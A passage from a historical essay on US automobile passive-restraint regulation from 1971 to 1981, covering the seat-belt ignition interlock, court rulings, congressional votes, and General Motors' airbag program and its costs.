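The October 1971 amendment postponed the rule and, until August 1975, let carmakers comply by fitting front seat belts with an ignition interlock. The agency had rejected interlocks in September 1970 as inconvenient and possibly unsafe.

Representative John Moss and Nader both said that the change of mind came from the White House, and that Ehrlichman had ordered Volpe's department to accept the interlock after Ford's visit. Nader cited a 1976 interview with Toms as confirmation, but according to Albaum, the passage he quoted concerns only the delay. Neither Ford executive mentions the interlock in the intelligible parts of the tape, but much of the recording is unclear, so this is weak evidence either way. The Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript* notes that archivists transcribed the tape only because a court ordered them to, in another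 suit against General Motors.

Circumstantial evidence points to Ford. The company told the agency in August 1970 that it was developing an interlock, promoted the idea repeatedly in 1971, and advertised it in *The Washington Post* that June. Iacocca claimed in his autobiography that he and Ford's engineers had come up with it. But seat belt manufacturers had proposed an interlock in June 1970, and Peugeot, Renault and a Japanese supplier also told the agency about it that year.

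Volpe's account of the negotiations, in a memorandum to Flanigan dated 31 August 1971, supports a more modest conclusion. He wrote that Ford and Chrysler expected to prove that belts with interlocks would save as many lives as passive restraints, after which the airbag requirement would disappear. Albaum concludes that the interlock probably emerged from these talks as a way to justify the delay. Even if the idea came from elsewhere, the White House bears some responsibility for the interlock, because Nixon ordered the talks and approved a summary that described it.

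### *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*

Volpe had hoped the postponement would make the carmakers' lawsuits pointless, but Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers continued theirs. General Motors did not sue. The Sixth Circuit ruled on 5 December 1972.

The judges let NHTSA require technology that did not yet exist. Otherwise, they reasoned, carmakers could block any improvement by not developing it, which Congress had passed the 1966 Act to prevent. They also pointed out that a House committee had rejected an industry proposal to tie the pace of safety standards to the manufacturers' pace of innovation. If a deadline proved too early, the agency could extend it.

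The court then found that an airbag rule was practicable, partly because of General Motors' 1970 statements about fitting airbags to all its 1975 models. By the time of the ruling, General Motors had cut its plan for 1973 from 150,000 cars to 1,000. The court still used the company's earlier optimism as evidence against its competitors, which may have taught the industry to be careful about what it promised.

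The carmakers won their challenge to the test dummy because its specification was so loose. Standard 208 limited the readings from instruments inside the dummy, including a limit of 60 g for the chest, except during very brief peaks. If two dummies' readings differed by 10%, for example, a car that scored 57 g in the maker's test could score about 63 g in the government's and fail. The judges held that the agency could not make manufacturers develop a new safety device and the means of testing it at the same time.

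The Center for Auto Safety, which had filed a brief supporting the agency, complained that this would let "the tail wag the dog". Judge John Peck replied for the majority that the center had confused the two. Under a performance standard, he wrote, the injury limits and the test are the dog, and the tail is whatever device the manufacturer chooses to meet them. A regulator that does not name a device has little to enforce except its test, so the test has to be precise. NHTSA was free to specify the dummy in complete detail, as it had acknowledged, because the ban on design standards did not apply to measuring instruments.

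The judges struck down the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it issued a better one. They also ordered it to reconsider the effect on convertibles and sports cars, because a soft-top car could not pass the rollover test and Congress had not meant to abolish such cars.

Judge William Miller agreed with his colleagues about the agency's powers but dissented on the test dummy. He thought that "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the Act applied the word to the injury limits, not to the equipment for checking them. In his view, NHTSA could require carmakers to help develop the dummy's specification and only had to give them the full version a reasonable time before the deadline. He argued that engineers improve test methods as a new technology needs them, so an agency that must perfect the test first cannot push the technology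 forward. He feared that the ruling would postpone airbags indefinitely.

Miller had a point about how technologies develop, but he overestimated how hard it would be to replace the dummy. General Motors and Alderson Research Laboratories had already developed a better one, the Hybrid II. NHTSA proposed it on 2 April 1973 and adopted it on 1 August, less than eight months after the decision. General Motors had also suggested ways to tighten the specification to the agency in 1971, so NHTSA could probably have avoided the defeat.

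Even so, the ruling delayed the agency by more than eight months. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the ruling had made the dummy its main concern. Volpe and Toms, the rule's strongest supporters in government, left after the 1972 election. The agency did not appeal, although Miller's dissent offered grounds to. General Motors blamed the late specification when it halved its plan for 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year.

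In February 1973 the Sixth Circuit ruled on Ford's separate challenge to the interlock rule. It let the interlock option stand but said NHTSA could not enforce injury limits for belts using a dummy the court had already rejected. The agency dropped those limits, so a carmaker could comply by fitting belts and an interlock, without showing that the car kept injuries below any particular level.

### Drivers against the interlock

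No research existed on whether interlocks worked. Toms later described the interlock as a way to give the manufacturers their delay while doing something that seemed likely to increase belt use. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop it, fearing that unreliable interlocks would annoy customers. Even Ford was nervous about the public's reaction. The agency called these worries speculative and said that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

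Interlocks arrived in the 1974 models, which went on sale in autumn 1973. The car would start only if the driver sat down before fastening the belt, so leaving the belt permanently buckled behind the seat did not work. Unfastening it later set off a light and a buzzer but did not stop the engine.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed city drivers and found that 44% of the 606 in cars with interlocks wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of the 2,246 in cars with only the earlier warning buzzer and light. The figures were 53% and 27% when drivers who wore only a lap belt were included. Even by that measure, the interlock had roughly doubled belt use, whereas a television campaign and warning buzzers had achieved almost nothing.

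General Motors counted 55% of drivers wearing shoulder belts in the Detroit area. Ford's figure of 63% for both lap and shoulder belts is probably too high, because its researchers were watching people who had come to discuss their new cars. In a later University of Michigan study of cars damaged badly enough to need towing, about ten times as many people wore both belts in 1974 cars as in 1973 cars, and those who wore them had fewer serious injuries.

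These results fell short of the 80 to 85% that Toms had once said might justify giving up on passive restraints. They were likely to get worse, because owners were having the interlock disconnected, often with help from mechanics. NHTSA made the same point in March 1974, when it proposed its new passive restraint rule. The proposal no longer covered the rear seats, because protecting them was not worth the cost.

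By 19 October 1973 the agency had received more than 400 letters about interlocks, and it estimated that over 98% of the writers opposed them. People who write to regulators are usually angry, so the letters exaggerate the hostility. In an Insurance Institute survey, at least 29% of drivers of 1974 cars named the interlock as one of the features they liked least. The complaints were understandable, because an interlock could leave someone stranded if it malfunctioned, and even a working one reminded drivers of the government's wishes at the start of every trip. Newspapers soon ran many stories about both problems.

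### What Congress did in 1974

On 12 August 1974, the House was debating a bill on free repairs for defective cars and on school bus safety. Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to ban the interlock and every belt warning except a light. It would also have required any restraint rule for 1977 and later models to let carmakers choose belts instead of passive restraints, which would have ended the airbag requirement in practice. Wyman said buyers should not have to pay an extra $200 to $300 a car, the carmakers' estimate for airbags.

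Other members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about individual liberty. Moss, the amendment's leading opponent, barely defended the interlock, which he blamed on the White House. He concentrated on saving the passive restraint rule. The House passed Wyman's amendment 339 to 49.

Safety groups and insurers then lobbied against the part on passive restraints. Claude Brinegar, Volpe's successor as Secretary of Transportation, had already written to Moss to oppose it. In September the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a different proposal, which would have banned the interlock and required Congress to approve any restraint other than a seat belt. Its sponsors withdrew it because they had attached it to the wrong bill, but they said the vote had put the Senate on record.

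The final law, which President Gerald Ford signed on 28 October 1974, was a compromise. It gave NHTSA 120 days to end the interlock and continuous buzzer requirements. NHTSA could still write a passive restraint rule, but airbags became harder to require because the agency had to hold public hearings and submit the rule to Congress, which then had 60 days to reject it. Later that year Congress ended the extra highway safety money it had offered in 1973 to states that made seat belts compulsory.

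In August 1974 NHTSA estimated that interlock belts in every car would prevent 7,000 deaths a year. By December it expected ordinary belts to prevent only 2,700, assuming that belt use would fall back to 20% without the interlock. Carmakers disputed the agency's figures, and the agency had changed its assumptions about how well belts worked between the two estimates. James Gregory, who had taken over the agency in 1973, later said he thought the interlock had saved lives.

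A federal appeals court later wrote, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, that the 1972 rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress". Congress had objected mainly to the interlock, a device that forced people to wear seat belts, but the dispute also delayed passive restraints, which would have required no action from them. The agency cited the dispute as its reason for postponing a final decision on Gregory's March 1974 proposal.

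## Why did automakers that had built airbags oppose requiring them?

In May 1975, Gregory held a five-day public meeting on his proposal, and every large American carmaker opposed it. Five years earlier, General Motors had offered to make airbags standard in all its cars by the 1975 model year. It had since spent $60 million on airbags but sold only about 10,000 cars with them, and it planned to drop them after the 1976 models.

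General Motors told the meeting that its airbags worked reliably and had injured nobody, and that it had no objection to passive restraints as such. It objected to a rule requiring them in every car, and it wanted airbags to develop through ordinary competition. Albaum points out that it was hard to see how that could happen when the company was about to stop selling them. Ford, by contrast, called airbags unproven.

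### The retreat at General Motors

General Motors' leaders had disagreed about airbags for years. In August 1971 Flanigan reported to Nixon that Edward Cole, the company's president, thought the technology might be ready by mid-1974. The heads of Ford and Chrysler would make no prediction. James Roche, General Motors' chairman, was "very negative", but he was due to retire that year, and Cole said he was dealing with Roche's opposition. Cole was an engineer who had developed Chevrolet's first V-8 engine, and Invention & Technology treats his support as critical to the airbag's survival at General Motors.

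Cole's own position shifted in 1973. On 22 June he wrote to Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar that the company had to put on hold its plans to build 100,000 airbag cars in the 1974 model year and a million in the next. He complained about the late dummy specification and asked the government to defer the passive restraint requirement indefinitely, or until it could arrange a proper phase-in. He also wrote that the main advantage of airbags appeared to be convenience. In August, after NHTSA had settled the dummy rule, he promised 50,000 airbag cars for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975.

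At a company seminar on the two days before Cole's letter, General Motors engineers presented evidence that belts could save more lives than airbags if people wore them. That evidence and the unsettled rule explain the start of the retreat better than the oil embargo, which began in October 1973, four months after the letter. The embargo then hurt sales of the large cars in which the company was putting airbags. That and a 23% fall in car sales in 1974 gave it further reasons to cut spending.

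*Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a 1982 background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a wider pattern in which carmakers announced plans to sell airbags or automatic belts whenever the government proposed a rule, and cut those plans whenever it delayed or changed the rule. If this account is right, the prospect of a requirement did much to keep the airbag projects going, and each postponement weakened them.

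In July 1974, two months before he retired, Cole told a conference of safety engineers that passive restraints should still be a top priority because people were not wearing their belts. General Motors' airbags had by then inflated in 14 real crashes, and he was satisfied that they worked. But he said the company strongly opposed requiring them in all cars. He wanted airbags to remain an option while engineers reduced their weight and cost.

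The split inside General Motors was real, but less neat than Ralph Nader's account of willing engineers against callous "bookkeepers and money managers". Engineers had produced the study that most helped the airbag's opponents, and Cole had signed the letter asking for an indefinite delay. Nader's column *What Kind of Logic Did Coleman Follow?*, written after Cole retired, listed him among the supporters of passive restraints. Cole did support the device, but he opposed the mandate in his last months as president. John DeLorean, another former General Motors executive, testified for the rule in 1975 and presented a cost-benefit study he had supervised for the insurer Allstate.

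### Cost

In a 1976 statement held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Transportation Secretary William Coleman listed the opponents' objections as effectiveness, cost, suspected hazards and the freedom to choose how much to pay for safety. On cost, the main estimates were:

| Year | Source of the estimate | Equipment | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Ford | Front-seat airbags | $100 |
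| 1971 | NHTSA, from suppliers' information | Front-seat airbags | About $50 |
| 1972 | A committee for the White House science office | Passive restraints | About $300 |
| 1974 | NHTSA | Front airbags and lap belts | $210 |
| 1975 | General Motors | Front airbags | $218 |
| 1976 | NHTSA | Front airbags | $190 |
| 1984 | NHTSA | Front airbags, at high volume | $320 |

NHTSA's first cost estimate was much too low. The agency answered Ford's 1971 advertisement within three days, relying on suppliers that wanted to sell airbags, and three years later its own estimate was about four times as high. By then the agency and General Motors were close to agreement. Gregory nevertheless argued in April 1976 that airbags would cost about half what the carmakers estimated, again relying on suppliers' figures. The 1984 figure comes from NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984). Inflation accounts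 for most of the rise, since $190 in 1976 was worth about $330 in 1982.

General Motors also said that it lost $250 on every airbag system it sold. NHTSA reported that the company charged between $225 and $315, so each system must have cost it around $500. General Motors estimated that a system would cost less than half of that if airbags were required. A requirement would therefore have removed much of the loss by spreading the cost of tooling over millions of cars. But the company would have had to invest before the first sale, and it said it would need another $400 million and 48 months.

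General Motors predicted that the added cost would reduce new car sales by 5% and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. In 1984 NHTSA estimated that a passive restraint costing up to $500 might reduce annual sales of 8 million cars by as many as 480,000 (6%) in the short run, but by no more than 160,000 (2%) in the long run. So a temporary drop of the size General Motors predicted was possible, but a permanent one was unlikely.

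Whether airbags were worth their cost depended on how many people would wear belts without them. In December 1974 NHTSA estimated that the benefits of airbags with lap belts would be 3.2 times their cost, compared with 1.8 times for lap and shoulder belts that few people wore. American carmakers had already rejected an earlier version of the analysis, disputing its figures for the cost of airbags, the value of deaths and injuries, and the effectiveness of airbags and belts. Only Volvo conceded that airbags seemed worth their cost to society, given how reluctant Americans were to wear belts.

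George Eads, an official at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which reviewed regulations for their effect on inflation, also had doubts about NHTSA's numbers. He asked whether belt laws would be better value, and noted that the United States seemed to be the only country choosing airbags. He proposed a federally funded trial of 500,000 airbag cars a year, so that the country would not be stuck with an expensive rule if NHTSA was wrong. Ford and Chrysler supported a large trial. Gregory replied that he could not suspend rulemaking to wait for the results.

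Eads's proposal was a reasonable way to deal with the uncertainty, but Lawrence Goldmuntz, whom he had commissioned to write a critique, was not neutral. Goldmuntz had urged the White House to postpone the passive restraint rule in 1971.

### Airbags against belts

The study presented at the General Motors seminar in June 1973 came from a panel of four company engineers. They reviewed 706 fatal crashes from 1967 to 1972 and judged what share of the victims each restraint could have saved:

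| Restraint | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lap belt, worn by everyone | 17% |
| Airbag alone | 18% |
| Airbag, with a lap belt worn by everyone | 29% |
| Lap and shoulder belt, worn by everyone | 31% |

General Motors used these results to argue that airbags were no better than belts. But few people wore belts. Around 1976, the government assumed that 15% of people in front seats wore lap and shoulder belts and 5% wore only a lap belt. At those rates, by the engineers' own figures, belts would prevent about 5.5% of deaths. Airbags in every car, with 20% of people also wearing a lap belt, would prevent about 20%. Lap and shoulder belts would do as well only if about 65% of people wore them.

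That calculation assumes people who wear belts are as likely to be in a deadly crash as people who do not. Careful drivers probably wear belts more often, so the true figure is likely above 65%. NHTSA's estimates were similar. Gregory put the break-even point at 72% in April 1976, and Coleman put it at 70%. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on how much belt use would match airbags, but disagreed over whether Americans would ever reach it.

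John Trees, an actuary at Allstate, criticized the General Motors study before a Senate committee in August 1973. He said that nobody had shown a panel's judgments of this kind to be reliable, and that the sample was biased. About half the cases came from Department of Transportation reports that the department itself considered unrepresentative. The other half came from a General Motors subsidiary that insured cars against damage but did not sell liability coverage. Its files contained too many single-car crashes, which tend to be more severe. Many single-car crashes are also rollovers, in which an airbag does little, so this bias probably hurt the airbag's score more than the belt's. General Motors still cited the study that October as a reason to wait for results from real roads.

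The company also argued that an airbag needed a lap belt to protect people as well as a lap and shoulder belt did, so the system was not truly passive. It had added lap belts to its own design for this reason, after building its first 1,000 airbag cars without belts. Allstate added belts to the cars it bought from that group. NHTSA accepted that lap belts were needed in rollovers, and assumed that people in airbag cars would wear them as rarely as people in other cars.

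Both sides wanted better data from the road, but General Motors sold too few airbag cars to provide it. *NHTSA's Evaluation of Air Cushion Restraint System Effectiveness (ACRS)* (Mela, 1974) explained that the agency had expected about 12,000 airbag cars to be in crashes by August 1975, with injuries in about 1,300 of them. That would have been enough to estimate how much airbags reduced injuries, to within a few percentage points. By May 1974, however, the agency expected no more than 8,000 airbag cars on the road by the end of the year, and would probably be able to judge only whether airbags did better or worse than belts.

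A year later General Motors told Gregory's meeting that its airbags had inflated in only 44 crashes, mostly at low speed, which was too few to justify replacing lap and shoulder belts. The company was right, but it was about to stop making the cars that could supply more cases. By April 1976 the total had reached 89 crashes, with four deaths and 20 moderate or severe injuries. Gregory called the field data the "Achilles heel" of his case, but thought there was enough to go ahead.

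Carmakers had a better case about the suspected hazards of airbags than their critics allowed. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls and found 123 sitting or standing where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation. The institute offered this as evidence that carmakers were exaggerating the danger, but it is about one child in 37, which would be a large number of children nationwide. In *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), Congress's auditors at the GAO warned of a potential danger to occupants who were out of position. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) describes serious injuries in General Motors cars, many in minor or moderate crashes, that could have happened because the person was close to the bag as it inflated.

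### Belt laws instead

Carmakers proposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts as a cheaper substitute. New cars already had lap and shoulder belts, so a law would cost buyers nothing. It would also protect people in older cars, whereas airbags would spread only as people replaced their cars. Even Coleman's department, which was considering a passive restraint rule, called belt laws the quickest way to achieve substantial safety benefits.

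The results abroad were good. Victoria's law raised belt use to 75% in metropolitan areas and 64% in rural ones, and deaths fell in rural areas too, by 13%. In New South Wales, deaths in 1972 were about 25% below the ten-year trend. In August 1976, Ontario's transportation minister told Coleman that belt use there was still 66%, well above the Insurance Institute's June count, and that in the first half of the year deaths were down 13% from a year earlier and injuries 18.5%. Australian belt use was therefore close to or above the level at which belts would match airbags, while Ontario's was probably just below it.

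Susan Baker, the Johns Hopkins researcher who had written with Haddon on passive protection, warned that the benefits of belt laws would be smaller than the rise in belt use suggested. Canadian evidence showed that young people and night-time drivers, who have more serious crashes, were the least likely to obey.

The larger problem was that no state passed a law requiring seat belt use until New York did in June 1984. At least 12 legislatures considered one in 1972 and 20 did in 1974, and Puerto Rico adopted one in 1973. Lee Iacocca of Ford and Richard Gerstenberg, who had succeeded Roche as chairman of General Motors, endorsed the idea in 1972. By 1976 the carmakers' association had hired a full-time consultant to coordinate its campaign in the states.

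Polls help explain the legislators' reluctance. In a 1978 survey that did not mention a penalty, 54% of people favored a belt law and 45% opposed it. When Gallup asked in 1977 about a law with a $25 fine, 17% were in favor and 76% against. In New Jersey, support fell from 39% to 30% when interviewers mentioned a $10 fine.

Haddon and Allstate replied to the carmakers that the country should have both belt laws and passive restraints. Gregory recommended the same in April 1976. He proposed a federal standard requiring each state to reach 75% belt use within three years, and a passive restraint rule in case the states failed. He thought few states would comply. The carmakers' argument for belt laws was strong on the merits, but in the 1970s they were offering an alternative that neither they nor the government could deliver.

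### The cars that General Motors sold

General Motors began selling airbags in full-size Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles in January 1974 and stopped after the 1976 model year. It could build 100,000 airbag cars a year but sold 10,243 in all, according to NHTSA, although Invention & Technology gives 10,321. That was 0.46% of the 2.2 million cars on which it offered airbags. To use its full capacity, General Motors would have needed about one buyer in seven to choose airbags.

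Airbags went on sale in the largest cars just as the energy crisis had sent buyers toward smaller ones. Anyone who ordered airbags had to give up the tilt steering wheel, a popular option on expensive cars. General Motors sold the system mainly as a comfort, because it removed the need for a shoulder belt, but customers worried that the bags would go off by accident, block their view or be expensive to replace.

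Cars with airbags did not need the ignition interlock that so many drivers hated, which should have helped sales. Mela mentions a suspicion that reckless drivers would buy airbags to avoid the interlock. But so few people bought airbags that either the exemption appealed to hardly anyone or most buyers did not know about it.

In 1975 General Motors commissioned a telephone survey of 475 people who had bought full-size Oldsmobiles. Of these, 68% had been at least somewhat aware of the airbag option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. Fifty-seven percent thought airbags would be beneficial if all cars had them, but only 1% had a great deal of interest in buying them at $300, compared with about 33% at $100.

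Dealers may have discouraged some of the others. In November 1976 Albert Karr of *The Wall Street Journal* described his difficulty buying an airbag car and reported that General Motors (GM) and its dealers had actively discouraged sales. When Karr asked Cole, by then retired, whether GM had created a desire for airbags, Cole answered "No." In September 1979 GM's president, Elliott Estes, said on television that the company "didn't really push" airbags. *Invention & Technology* calls the newspaper's accusation bizarre, given how much GM had spent on engineering.

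*A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, a 1983 study by the research firm National Analysts for NHTSA, drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. The firm found no evidence that General Motors lacked commitment. It blamed weak sales on unenthusiastic dealers, consumer fears that the company's market research had missed, and the decision to sell airbags only in large cars. Some enthusiastic dealers came to regret stocking the cars, but no skeptical dealers were won over. The firm concluded that any future campaign would have to calm people's fears before mentioning the price.

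These accounts can be reconciled. General Motors' spending shows that it meant to make airbags, but a company can invest heavily in a product and still sell it badly. The admissions by Cole and Estes deserve weight, although Cole had left the company by the time he spoke and Estes was looking back several years. The sale therefore showed that customers would not seek out this airbag at this price in these cars, but it was weak evidence on whether they would accept airbags that came with every car.

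### Surveys that disagreed

The results of surveys of the wider public depended heavily on who asked and how. In 1971 General Motors showed 630 recent car buyers near Chicago several restraints and films of them working. About half preferred airbags, both before and after they heard the price. The company did not publish the result at the time, and Representative John Burton later accused it of suppressing evidence that consumers liked airbags. In 1972 Chrysler interviewed 270 couples in Kansas City, giving them a list with many disadvantages of airbags and few of seat belts. 84% preferred seat belts and 3% preferred airbags.

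In a 1978 poll for Consumer Alert, a group that argued against the requirement, 47% of people at first preferred airbags to ordinary belts. Interviewers then mentioned the $200 price, the $500 cost of replacing a bag, what buyers already paid for safety and emission equipment, and how effective each device was. By the end, only 14% still preferred airbags.

Support for requiring airbags fell sharply as the price rose. In a 1983 survey for General Motors, 51% of new car buyers favored a requirement if it added $100 to the price of a car, 35% if it added $320, and 19% if it added $500. In 1984 NHTSA reviewed 12 surveys that asked whether the government should require passive restraints. Eight found more people in favor than against, but only two of the 12 had given a price. The polls that gave no price overstate support for a rule that would cost buyers several hundred dollars.

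When General Motors surveyed owners of its 1976 cars, only 4% of those with airbags said they would refuse free airbags in their next car, compared with 30% of those without. Some of the airbag owners had chosen airbags because they already liked them, but 45% said the car they wanted had come with them. This suggests that familiarity reduced the fear, which helped the case for a requirement.

Ben Kelley of the Insurance Institute told Gregory's meeting in 1975 that public acceptance was not a proper test of the rule. The Secretary of Transportation took a different view, and in 1979 an appeals court did too.

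### Contracts with a way out

On 6 December 1976, a month after President Ford lost the election, Coleman announced that he would not require passive restraints. He was convinced that airbags worked and that companies could produce them at a reasonable cost, and he estimated that passive restraints would prevent 12,000 deaths a year. But he believed that most Americans would reject them, and that Congress might then overturn the rule, as it had with the interlock. He proposed instead that the companies sell 500,000 cars with passive restraints over two years, so the public could get used to them.

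On 18 January 1977 he announced the agreements. Ford would build 140,000 cars with driver airbags over the 1980 and 1981 model years, for an extra $50 each, if it could find product liability insurance. General Motors would have the capacity to build 300,000 airbag cars and would spend $5 million to $15 million promoting them. Both companies were willing to sell airbags in large numbers at prices agreed with the government.

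But the automakers insisted on the right to end the agreements if the department proposed another passive restraint rule, and Coleman had to accept. Jimmy Carter's administration took office two days later.

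## How was the 1977 rule repealed, and why did the Supreme Court object?

Coleman chose a demonstration over a mandate in December 1976, although his own figures favored the mandate. He estimated that belts prevented about 3,000 deaths a year at the rate Americans then wore them, and that airbags across the front seat would prevent about 12,100 if one person in five also wore a lap belt. Gregory had used nearly the same figures and recommended a rule. According to Albaum, the two men differed over how much public hostility mattered. Gregory expected the safety benefits to outweigh it in the end. Coleman feared that Congress would veto a mandate. He thought a veto would damage public trust in safety rules, and his department estimated that it would cost the industry $600 million if carmakers had already prepared to comply.

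The interlock affair gave him reason for this fear. But a demonstration could reassure the public only if it took place, and the agreements he negotiated let the companies withdraw easily.

### The agreements of January 1977

Coleman wanted the demonstration to start in September 1978. At least half of the 500,000 cars would have airbags for the whole front seat, at no more than $100 a car, and the rest would have a driver's airbag at $50. He estimated that the program would cost $86 million, with buyers paying $36 million and the industry paying most of the remainder.

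The companies agreed to somewhat less. Ford's 140,000 cars and the 300,000 that General Motors would be able to build were for the 1980 and 1981 model years, about a year later than Coleman wanted. Volkswagen promised at least 125,000 cars with automatic belts between 1975 and 1980, including cars it had already sold. Mercedes-Benz promised 2,250 cars with driver airbags at up to $425 each. Three insurers offered or confirmed a 30% discount on medical coverage for cars with full front airbags.

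The agreements would run until August 1983 at the latest. The companies understandably insisted on the right to withdraw if the department proposed another rule, since they did not want to pay for a trial and a mandate at the same time. But the clause meant Coleman's successor could not use the trial to prepare the public while writing a rule.

Brock Adams, a former Democratic congressman, said on television in February 1977 that he could not "rationalize" Coleman's plan. In late March he proposed a new rule and agreed with a reporter that the demonstration was "now out the window". He doubted that the 1966 Act allowed a Secretary to reject a standard because consumers might dislike it. He also thought Coleman had drawn the wrong lesson from the interlock, because it forced people to do something and passive restraints did not. He objected that the demonstration would delay passive restraints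 by five to eight years while fuel-economy rules pushed the industry toward smaller cars, whose occupants needed more protection.

Adams still asked the companies to honor the agreements voluntarily. Volkswagen kept selling automatic belts. Henry Ford II replied that Ford would not go ahead, because the department had already decided the question. Thomas Murphy, the chairman of General Motors, planned his own test, offering airbags as an option in all the company's large cars. By 1981 General Motors had abandoned that plan too.

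### What Adams required

Adams issued the rule on 30 June 1977. It required passive protection in the front seats, and the Department of Transportation's *Motor vehicle occupant crash protection* (1977) set the compliance dates by wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. Cars with a wheelbase of more than 114 inches had to comply from 1 September 1981, those with a wheelbase of more than 100 inches a year later, and all cars from 1 September 1983. Large cars came first because they had more room for airbags and engineers already had designs for them.

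Joan Claybrook, the new head of NHTSA, had recommended starting a year earlier. She later told Albaum that Adams's staff worried about a phase-in that began during his planned 1980 Senate campaign. Adams had also heard Edward Cole testify that the industry needed six years, and other senior officials at NHTSA thought the carmakers needed the extra year for design and tooling. On Claybrook's schedule, large cars with passive restraints would have been on sale before Ronald Reagan became President in January 1981, and a repeal would probably have been harder to justify.

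The department estimated that airbags would add $112 to the price of a car, while General Motors estimated $193 and Ford $235. The department put the extra cost of automatic belts at $25. In the existing airbag cars, it found 38 people with moderate or worse injuries, compared with the 91 it would have expected in similar cars without airbags. It conceded that the difference was not statistically significant, but Adams argued that the law did not require him to wait for that kind of proof.

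The department assumed that carmakers would put airbags in about 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. But the rule was a performance standard, so carmakers could use any device that passed the crash test. In April, Ralph Nader had warned Adams to watch for carmakers acting together to meet the standard with belts.

### Congress and the 1979 court ruling

Under the 1974 law, Congress had 60 days to reject the rule. Representative E. G. Shuster introduced a resolution against it seven minutes after Adams finished his press conference, and 162 members of the House eventually sponsored the resolution. A committee narrowly shelved it on 12 October 1977, so it never reached a vote of the full House. The Senate voted 65 to 31 the same day to shelve its own version.

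Later votes were less favorable to the rule. Congress barred the department from putting it into effect in 1979 and 1980, which had little effect because the first deadline was in 1981. In December 1979 the House voted 320 to 73 for an amendment by Representative David Stockman that would have let buyers choose ordinary belts, but it did not become law. In 1980 the House voted 209 to 192 for a bill that would have made the five largest sellers of cars offer airbags on at least one line, but it failed because its sponsors had chosen a procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

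Opponents on both sides also went to court. The Pacific Legal Foundation argued that the evidence for airbags was too thin and the public too hostile. Nader argued that the law did not allow a four-year wait. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both challenges in February 1979, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*.

The judges accepted the results of more than 2,000 airbag crash tests, even though more people had died in frontal crashes of the roughly 12,000 airbag cars on the road than the tests had predicted. They thought the sample was small and several of the accidents were extraordinary. But their main reason was that if the law lets an agency push an industry beyond what it can already do, the agency must be able to rely on experiments, provided that it then monitors results on the road and corrects the rule.

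Adams had said that the law did not require him to consider public acceptance. The judges held that it did, but found that he had considered it adequately by explaining why airbags would not annoy drivers as the interlock had. They also held that an agency reversing a policy must show that it is changing the policy deliberately and not just ignoring it. Adams had met this requirement when he reversed Coleman's decision, and it also applied to the next administration when it reversed his.

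### How automatic belts became detachable

The weakness that undid the rule went back to 1974. Judge Abner Mikva set out the history in the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982). When NHTSA first provided for automatic belts in 1971, it suggested an emergency release that would let a person out without separating the belt. In April 1974, at a carmaker's suggestion, it allowed an ordinary buckle instead, as long as an interlock and a buzzer prompted people to refasten it. Congress banned both devices that autumn. NHTSA then removed them from its rule but kept the buckle.

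After that, a carmaker could comply by installing a belt that the owner could unfasten once and never use again. In 1978 General Motors asked to use a safer design, the continuous belt, which has no buckle and releases slack from a spool so that a person can climb out. NHTSA allowed continuous belts but did not require them.

By 1981 carmakers planned to put airbags in less than 1% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Of the sixteen that took part in that year's rulemaking, two said they would use detachable belts, three expected to, five predicted that the industry would, and six did not say.

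Cost explains much of the change. NHTSA estimated in 1981 that airbags would cost between $200 and $330 a car if every car had them, but as much as $1,200 if a company built only 10,000 a year. A company that chose airbags while its competitors chose belts could pay several times what airbags would cost under a universal requirement. General Motors said it could not sell them at $1,100. Ford had blamed earlier delays on its concern about children sitting out of position. In February 1981 it cancelled its airbag program for the Lincoln, citing the shrinking market for large cars, rising costs, low expected sales, and the prospect of a regulation requiring detachable belts.

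### The industry's troubles and the first delay

The Iranian revolution of 1979 had raised fuel prices and sent buyers toward small cars, many of them Japanese. Chrysler avoided bankruptcy that year only with a federally guaranteed loan. In 1980 sales of American-made cars fell by 21%, and by early 1981 about 200,000 car workers had lost their jobs. Some Democrats were also concerned about the industry. Neil Goldschmidt, Carter's last Transportation Secretary, wrote in his final days in office that the government could have "short-circuited" the fight over airbags by paying part of their cost.

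In December 1980 Stockman, who was about to become Reagan's budget director, listed the airbag rule among the regulations to rescind quickly. In February 1981 Drew Lewis, the new Transportation Secretary, proposed delaying the deadline for large cars by a year, and he told a meeting of car dealers that he would have liked four years. On 6 April the White House announced the delay and a review of the whole rule as part of a package of relief for carmakers.

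NHTSA estimated that the one-year delay would lead to between 75 and 490 additional deaths and between 1,800 and 11,600 additional serious injuries. It also estimated that without the delay, the industry would lose 100,000 sales of large cars, $292 million in profit and 13,200 jobs.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, whose work the insurers supported, calculated that the delay would cost society about five times what it saved, and that repealing the rule would have a net cost of about $4.5 billion. His analysis differed from NHTSA's mainly in assuming that 60% of people would use automatic belts, while the agency thought the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 60%. Henry Grabowski, an economist whose study had no sponsor, also found large benefits from automatic belts, and maintained that there would be some benefit even if their use was only 15 to 20% higher than that of ordinary belts.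 He found almost no benefit from airbags, because of their price. The dispute over the rule had therefore become one about how many people would leave a detachable belt fastened.

### The repeal

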